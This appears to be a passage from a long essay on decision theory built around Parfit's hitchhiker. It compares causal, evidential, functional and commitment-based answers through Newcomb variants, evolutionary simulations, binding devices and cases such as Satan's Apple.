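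Burgess argues that the figures favouring one box rely on evidence the agent would have only if they performed the act in question. The agent must deliberate using the evidence they actually have, and on that evidence taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

In the hitchhiker's case, the second stage begins in the desert, once the driver has finished studying the hitchhiker's face, even if the driver hasn't yet offered or refused a ride. From then on, Burgess's reasoning favours refusing to pay in town.

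A hitchhiker may not know whether the driver has already looked. Suppose they can set up a binding device for free, and would certainly get the ride if the driver has already looked. Using the device leaves them 979,010 better off if the driver hasn't looked yet and 1,000 worse off otherwise. They should use it if the probability that the driver hasn't looked is above about 0.00102.

This is the same threshold as for q, but an ordinary causal reasoner accepts it here because setting up the device is a present act that may influence a future reading. In the example with q, the reading has already happened, and the passenger is unsure only about what it depended on. An ordinary causal reasoner could therefore give each possibility a 1% chance, set up the device in the desert, and still refuse to pay voluntarily in town.

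Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle and concludes that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. A hitchhiker in the first stage therefore has a reason to intend to pay, but still needs something to make that intention last into the second stage.

A functional agent doesn't need to commit during the first stage, which *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* calls "costless commitment". When facing an accurate predictor, the agent acts as if its decision process were as visible as a public promise, and chooses what it would have wanted to promise. The commitment is costless only if the agent is right about the predictor. If the driver rescues everyone and the agent mistakenly believes that the rescue depended on its decision, it pays 1,000 for a rescue it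 would have received anyway.

### Agents who exist because they would pay

Some agents may believe that their existence depended on how they would choose. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a trustworthy being offers a person two boxes that each contain $100. The person may take both or only Box B. The being then explains that a god, Prometheus, created the person from a blueprint. Prometheus looked through many blueprints and used only those he predicted would grow into people who take only Box B. His predictions were very accurate but not perfect.

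The $100 in the other box corresponds to the hitchhiker's fare, and existing corresponds to the ride. An ordinary causal reasoner takes both boxes. Someone who follows Barnett's theory takes only Box B if they value having existed and think the blueprint already contained their way of deciding. The same reasoning applies to a computer program whose designer inspected many drafts and ran only one that would pay.

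*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* casts natural selection in the role of the driver. It uses the term "Parfitian filter" for situations, like the hitchhiker's, that only agents with a suitable way of deciding get through. Parents who were unwilling to sacrifice for their children left fewer descendants, so most people alive today have inherited a willingness to do so. The post suggests that moral intuitions originated this way, including the feeling that one should repay a rescuer even when doing so brings no further benefit.

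A filter selects agents by their behavior, which several kinds of mind could produce. The post considers two explanations of why a rescued passenger pays. The passenger may value the rescuer's gain for its own sake, or may be purely self-interested and use a decision theory that gets them through the filter. The post favors the second explanation because it assumes fewer basic values. A commenter replies that natural selection more plausibly left people with ordinary decision theory, made them bad at lying, and gave them an aversion to breaking promises. If breaking a promise feels worse than losing 1,000, the passenger pays under ordinary CDT.

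Schwarz makes a similar argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that evolution can produce agents who cooperate or resist blackmail by changing what they care about, and he would design a successful agent by making it a causal reasoner who cares about others. If he is right, an agent's belief that its ancestors were selected for paying makes it more likely that the agent will pay, but doesn't show which decision theory it uses. In the earlier calculation, this belief raises m, so the rescue is weaker evidence about the driver. It doesn't raise q, because it isn't evidence about how this driver chose whom to rescue.

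*You're in Newcomb's Box* asks whether such agents also owe something to the process that selected them. If people should repay Prometheus by taking one box, perhaps they should also repay evolution by having as many children as possible, even through cruelty or deceit. The post asks readers to refute this argument, and commenters give two main replies.

One reply is that anyone considering the question already exists. A commenter imagines that people make the same choice as their parents 95% of the time, and that evolution "predicts" they will. Since a living person knows that their parents had children, the 5% who choose differently lose nothing. But this reasoning takes the person's existence as given, just as a passenger who follows causal decision theory takes the ride as given. Anyone who accepts it in general should also take both of Prometheus's boxes and refuse to pay the driver.

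The other reply is that evolution responded to what the person's ancestors did, not to the person now choosing. As in the smoking lesion case, genes may influence both a person's inclinations and their ancestors' success, but the choice doesn't influence those genes. This reply is compatible with repaying Prometheus and the driver, because both responded to the agent's own way of deciding. Barnett can accept this reply if genes only influence a policy and don't implement it.

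The second reply is less helpful to an agent who follows functional decision theory and whose ancestors did too. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that they would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed the same theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. According to Schwarz, the man will therefore have children if he follows the theory, and he will end up much worse off than a causal reasoner would.

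The theory's advice depends on what the son believes about his father. Suppose a life without children is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with them 60, and never existing 0. Let z be the probability that his father followed the theory, and suppose his father would otherwise have had him anyway. Having children is worth 60 and remaining childless is worth 100(1 − z), so he should have children if z is above 0.4.

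A defender of functional decision theory can object that Schwarz's comparison is uneven, because only the functional agent has a father who shares his theory. If the causal reasoner's father had also followed CDT, he would have had no children, so the causal reasoner would not exist. The comparison then resembles the earlier one between payers and refusers.

On Barnett's theory, the advice could depend on how the son acquired his way of deciding. If he developed it independently, his policy had no influence on his father, and he should remain childless. But if his father taught him the procedure exactly, its earliest implementation may be in his father's brain. By the reasoning Barnett applies to the algorithm on the whiteboard, an intervention on the son's policy would change the father's choice too, and the son should have children.

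## Is paying rational, or only being someone who will pay?

The hitchhiker has good reason to want to be a payer until the driver has looked. Parfit accepted this but still held that each payment would be irrational. Joyce takes a similar view of Newcomb's problem. He thinks an agent who expects to meet the predictor should become a one-boxer if they can, but an agent already facing the boxes should take both, whichever type they are. He sees no inconsistency in this because deciding what type of agent to become is a separate choice from deciding which boxes to take.

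### The robber and the drug

Parfit's armed-robbery case, which he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, is meant to show that advice about how to act can differ from advice about what kind of person to be. A man threatened by a robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. This makes the robber's threats useless, and it also gives the robber less reason to kill the family. If the man simply handed over the gold, the robber might well kill them all, because they could report the number of his car. A man who has taken the drug is unlikely to write down a number plate.

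Barnett agrees that taking the drug is rational but doubts that the man's drugged acts are irrational. They belong to the course of action with the best outcome, so a theory that evaluates policies approves of them. The disagreement is clearest over whether to write down the robber's number plate. Once the robber has driven off he can't retaliate, so a clear-headed causal reasoner would write it down, but Barnett's agent would not, even if she had somehow survived without the drug. She would still take the drug if she could, because the robber can't read her policy and needs a visible sign.

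The claim about surviving without the drug seems to go further than Barnett's own formula. If the robber responds only to the drug, an undrugged agent's policy on number plates doesn't influence him, so she gains nothing by letting him escape. The reply also fits some of the drugged man's acts better than others. Parfit mentions a risk that the man will harm himself or his children before the police arrive. Running that risk may be worthwhile, but actually hurting a child does nothing to help the plan.

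The hitchhiker's case suits Barnett better, because the driver is trying to predict the payment itself. The dispute also has practical consequences here. Suppose someone in town offers the passenger a free pill that removes the disposition to pay, and the passenger will never need another driver. A causal reasoner should take the pill, because it saves 1,000. Barnett's agent should decline it, because a driver who foresaw that she would take it would have left her in the desert.

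### If refusers are so clever, why aren't they rich?

The usual argument for paying is that payers end up better off. Decision theorists call it the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a question the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper imagined someone asking people who take both of Newcomb's boxes. Both sides accept the earlier figures, which give payers an expected 989,010 and refusers 10,000.

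Joyce answers that one-boxers were offered better options. In Newcomb's problem, an agent gets N by taking one box and N + 1,000 by taking both, and the prediction has already fixed N. One-boxers usually leave with more because N was larger for them, but each of them could have had 1,000 more. Similarly, most payers get to choose between 999,000 and 1,000,000, while most refusers never reach the cash machine.

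The standard causal reply is that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. Meacham finds this consistent but unsatisfying. It explains why a causal theorist can ignore the argument, but it doesn't remove the impression that something is wrong with a theory whose followers can expect to end up poor. The reply also assumes what is in dispute, because someone who thinks a predictable reward makes an act rational will deny that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

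Causal theorists have also tried to turn the question against evidential decision theory. Gibbard and Harper made the boxes transparent, in which case evidential reasoners also take both and usually get only $1,000. Frank Arntzenius imagined ten baseball games in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox each time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether they will win it. A causal reasoner ignores this and backs the Yankees, for an expected gain of $7 over the ten games. An evidential reasoner notices that a winning bet pays more on the Red Sox and a losing bet costs less, so they back the Red Sox every time, for an expected loss of $7.

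These examples do little to defend refusing to pay the driver. Evidential reasoners refuse too, so if the hitchhiker's case counts against anyone, it counts against them. An updateless agent who chooses a policy before hearing the predictor would back the Yankees and leave the $1,000 in the transparent box. If the argument from riches favours any theory, it favours one that recommends paying.

### Testing acts and testing theories

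Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, tries to turn this argument into a general method. He compares decision theorists to pharmaceutical researchers, who learn what a drug does by testing it rather than deducing its effects from first principles. Decision theorists can likewise test their theories in thought experiments, where the description of each problem determines the results.

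He takes the idea partly from Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and picking at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads", so they win more often than that. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

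Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which independent variable to choose, meaning what an experimenter should change. If the experimenter varies acts and controls for everything the acts don't cause, people who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer. If the experimenter varies people's decision theories, predictors respond to the difference and one-boxers usually get the million. Both results also hold when the boxes are transparent. Since both experiments measure causal effects, someone can favour one box without accepting evidential decision theory.

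This diagnosis is helpful, but it doesn't show that the second experiment is the one that matters to a person making a choice. Greene appeals to the connection between rationality and success, but a causal theorist can reply that a successful act is one that leaves the agent better off than the alternatives would have.

It is also unclear which agents should take part in the experiment. Decision theorists usually say that what is rational depends on an agent's beliefs, whereas success also depends on the facts. Greene therefore asks the experimenter to describe everything in the agent's point of view that is relevant to the decision, imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and work out the average results there. His method doesn't specify which beliefs are relevant, so it leaves open whether the hitchhiker's description includes the ride, and therefore whether the experiment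 starts in town or in the desert. As in the experiments that MacDermott and colleagues describe, the starting point determines who does better, so the method needs an independent reason to start in the desert.

### Payers in a simulated population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* uses computer simulations to make the comparison. The paper introduces the hitchhiker problem with a driver who detects lies 70% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, payers would expect 699,300 and refusers 300,000. The simulations use the transparent Newcomb problem, which the paper treats as equivalent to the hitchhiker problem.

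The population starts with 3,000 agents, half causal and half functional. In each generation, every agent faces the boxes 100 times. The program then copies 1% of the agents, with high earners more likely to be picked, and removes 1%, with low earners more likely to be picked. It also reassigns 0.1% to a random type. The small prize is 1,000, the large prize is 10,000 and the predictor is right 99% of the time. A functional agent therefore expects 9,910 per round and a causal agent expects 1,100. Functional agents quickly took over, and did so within 200 generations even when every agent was causal at the start.

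The paper also reports six runs of 500 generations with random prizes and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%. Functional agents quickly came to dominate in three of them, where the lowest accuracy was 68.9%. These results are roughly what we should expect. Leaving the small prize behind is better when the accuracy is above H / (2H − L), where H is the large prize and L is the small one. This is the hitchhiker's break-even formula again, and random draws of this kind meet the condition about 61% of the time. When they don't, functional agents take both boxes too, and the two types earn the same.

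Another simulation uses a prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 agents, divided equally between functional agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who represent causal reasoners. Each agent receives a signal that identifies its opponent's type correctly 90% of the time, and functional agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another functional agent. In the first generation, functional agents average 6.8 points per game, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. They eventually dominate if the signal is accurate at least about 65% of the time. They can also take over a population made up mostly of defectors, but only because random changes of type keep adding functional agents.

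The paper acknowledges a flaw in this simulation. When every agent is functional, an agent that receives the wrong signal still defects, even though it should be certain that its opponent is functional.

The paper presents the simulations as a way to dissolve philosophical questions about rationality by showing which agents spread. A causal theorist would have predicted the same winners, because the program rewards agents for how a predictor expects them to act. The program also tests behaviour rather than the reasoning behind it. In the transparent Newcomb simulation, an agent counts as functional if it leaves the small prize behind whenever the formula favours doing so. Resolute choosers and causal reasoners who hated breaking promises would have spread just as fast if they had done the same. The simulations are good evidence that agents disposed to pay can do well when others can detect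 that disposition, but both sides already accepted this.

### Whose results should count?

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory and later published his objections, denies that functional agents simply do better. He argues that causal agents do better among people who face the same choice with the same money in front of them, and that functional agents do better only if the comparison also includes the situations they are more likely to reach or avoid.

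Schwarz accepts that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But the result then depends on the environment. If somebody offered functional agents only bad options and causal agents good ones, the engineer should build a causal agent. One commenter replies that no theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them just for holding it. Schwarz prefers a test that compares results across a wide range of problems, however the agents came to face them. He thinks selfish causal agents generally do better on this test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

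Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. Schwarz answers that a causal theorist won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. A hitchhiker who refuses to pay could say the same about the ride. Limiting the claim to fair problems therefore doesn't give a neutral way to compare the theories.

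Like Barnett, Schwarz objects to the impossible supposition that a functional agent must make about its own procedure. He adds that an agent who makes it while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic has incoherent probabilities, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. The theory also needs to specify whether the procedure's answers to other problems stay the same. If they could change, an agent might pay the driver because of the benefits of choosing differently in some unrelated problem. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who pays, much as Barnett's agent does, but he would still reject the advice to pay.

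Schwarz also thinks functional decision theory gives the wrong advice, whatever its formal details. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and refusing would have no effect on future blackmailers. The theory recommends refusing, as in the earlier blackmail case. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the person can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

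### Students who reason as if they were already bound

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many of the undergraduates he taught who favoured one box agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent. They were therefore not following evidential decision theory. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor put the million there.

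Schwarz thinks this argument is convincing for someone who knows about the problem before the prediction and can bind themselves. By binding, he means turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, so the bound agent later takes one box without deciding to. A rational agent might therefore end up taking one box, but could not rationally decide to take it. On this view, a passenger who bound themselves in the desert pays the driver, but the only rational decision was the earlier one to bind themselves.

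But the students were applying the argument to people who hadn't heard about the boxes in advance. Someone could defend this by saying that everyone should commit to one-boxing now, in case they ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon works out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in the demon's game. If the demon predicts correctly, those who do so get $1,000 if they are committed to one-boxing in the ordinary problem and $1,001,000 if they are committed to two-boxing there.

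If both predictors are 99% accurate, being a one-boxer is worth $979,000 more than being a two-boxer in the ordinary problem and $980,000 less in the demon's game. Binding oneself in advance is therefore worthwhile only if the ordinary problem is at least slightly more likely than the demon's, and Schwarz sees no reason to assume that it is. A commenter replies that people reward trustworthiness all the time, as the driver does in Parfit's hitchhiker, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz agrees that problems like Newcomb's might be common if people cared only about simple things such as money, but he points out that real people also care about integrity, reputation and other people's welfare.

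Newcomb's Revenge is a problem for committing oneself before knowing which predictors one will meet. It doesn't count against committing to pay while still in the desert, because by then the hitchhiker knows that this driver rescues people who will pay.

### Does the inability to bind oneself excuse a theory?

If the only trouble with refusing to pay is that the hitchhiker could not bind themselves to pay, a causal theorist might blame the hitchhiker's situation rather than the theory. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne proposed this kind of defence in 2004, with a case called Satan's Apple. Satan divides an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth the fraction of the apple it makes up, so eating the whole apple is worth 1. But if Eve accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from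 Eden, a loss of 10.

Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, accepting one more makes her slightly better off. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9, although declining every piece would have left her with 0. If she could bind herself, she would accept a large but finite number and stay in Eden. The three philosophers conclude that rational agents who can't bind themselves are open to exploitation in such cases, but that this doesn't show they are following a bad theory.

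Meacham turns this defence into a principle. If a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. By this principle, the hitchhiker's case wouldn't count against CDT, since causal reasoners with a way to bind themselves would use it and get the ride.

But Meacham shows that the principle also excuses EDT in the cases that causal theorists use against it. An evidential reasoner who could bind themselves would commit to taking one box before seeing into the transparent boxes, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing the baseball predictor. The principle doesn't help CDT if Newcomb's predictor made the prediction before the agent was born. The agent could never have influenced that prediction, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes even if they can bind themselves. A causal theorist who adopts the principle therefore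 loses two replies to the argument from riches and still has to answer the original argument.

Meacham rejects the principle anyway. An agent with a binding device faces a different problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in this one. He compares it with the suggestion that a theory's bad results don't matter if its followers would avoid them by randomising in a way that no predictor could foresee. (Schwarz draws the same comparison but is more sympathetic to both ideas. He has argued that ideally rational agents can randomise, and he is inclined to say that they can also bind themselves.)

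Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, which applies only if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding. This doesn't help CDT, because his cohesive decision theory, which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do, avoids disaster in Eden without a binding device. It doesn't excuse refusing to pay the driver either, since hitchhikers who follow any of several theories get home without one. But a critic still has to show that refusing is a bad result. Causal theorists may regret that refusers stay in the desert and still think that a refuser who reaches town chooses correctly in not paying.

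### Paying out of loyalty to one's past self

A recent LessWrong post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes dropping the question of whether paying is rational. It asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. The post imagines a passenger at the cash machine who wants to keep the 1,000 and considers paying obviously irrational, but can't bring themselves to refuse, out of a kind of loyalty to their past self. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how we should "force our future selves to be irrational". This is close to Parfit's position, but is meant to produce the same behaviour as functional decision theory.

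To test the idea, the post adapts a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn the person to death, and the right-hand box will cover the room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the box only because it expected the person to see the bomb and take the right-hand box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left-hand box almost guarantees avoiding both the bomb and the glitter, so functional decision theory recommends taking the box with the bomb. The post argues that dying out of loyalty to one's earlier self is counterintuitive, but easier to understand than dying because it is the rational choice.

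According to the post, the great commitment is beneficial by definition, but its content depends on which predictors a person was likely to meet. If vengeful demons were as common as ordinary predictors, committing to take one box would not have been good. The timing also matters, as it did for the passenger who changed theories in the car. The imagined passenger is relieved to have made the commitment before going into the desert.

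It is also unclear why the passenger pays. Like the unenforced resolutions discussed earlier, the commitment may have removed the choice, just as a device would. Or the passenger may hate refusing so much that ordinary CDT recommends paying, though few people would hate it enough to prefer burning to death. If the passenger could refuse and would feel no worse for it, calling the payment loyalty doesn't explain why loyalty should outweigh 1,000.

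The post's author doesn't fully endorse commitment theory and considers functional decision theory closer to the truth. The author offers commitment theory mainly to persuade people who find functional decision theory's claims absurd. A commenter whom the author calls Wei objects that commitment theory gives up too much. Wei thinks that what "rational" means matters more than making the advice palatable, and doesn't want to concede that people should make themselves irrational when there may be an account on which they can be rational at all times. The author suggests that rationality might instead have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. Wei worries that this would win more support in the short run but cause more confusion later.

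Other commenters ask whether someone already looking at the bomb should still take it. One says no, unless the person might be a simulation that the predictor is using. Another, who supports functional decision theory, agrees that its defenders need an answer for someone who really is in that situation. A passenger who has reached town can likewise ask whether to still pay, with much less at stake, and being told that people who pay are more likely to get there doesn't answer the question.
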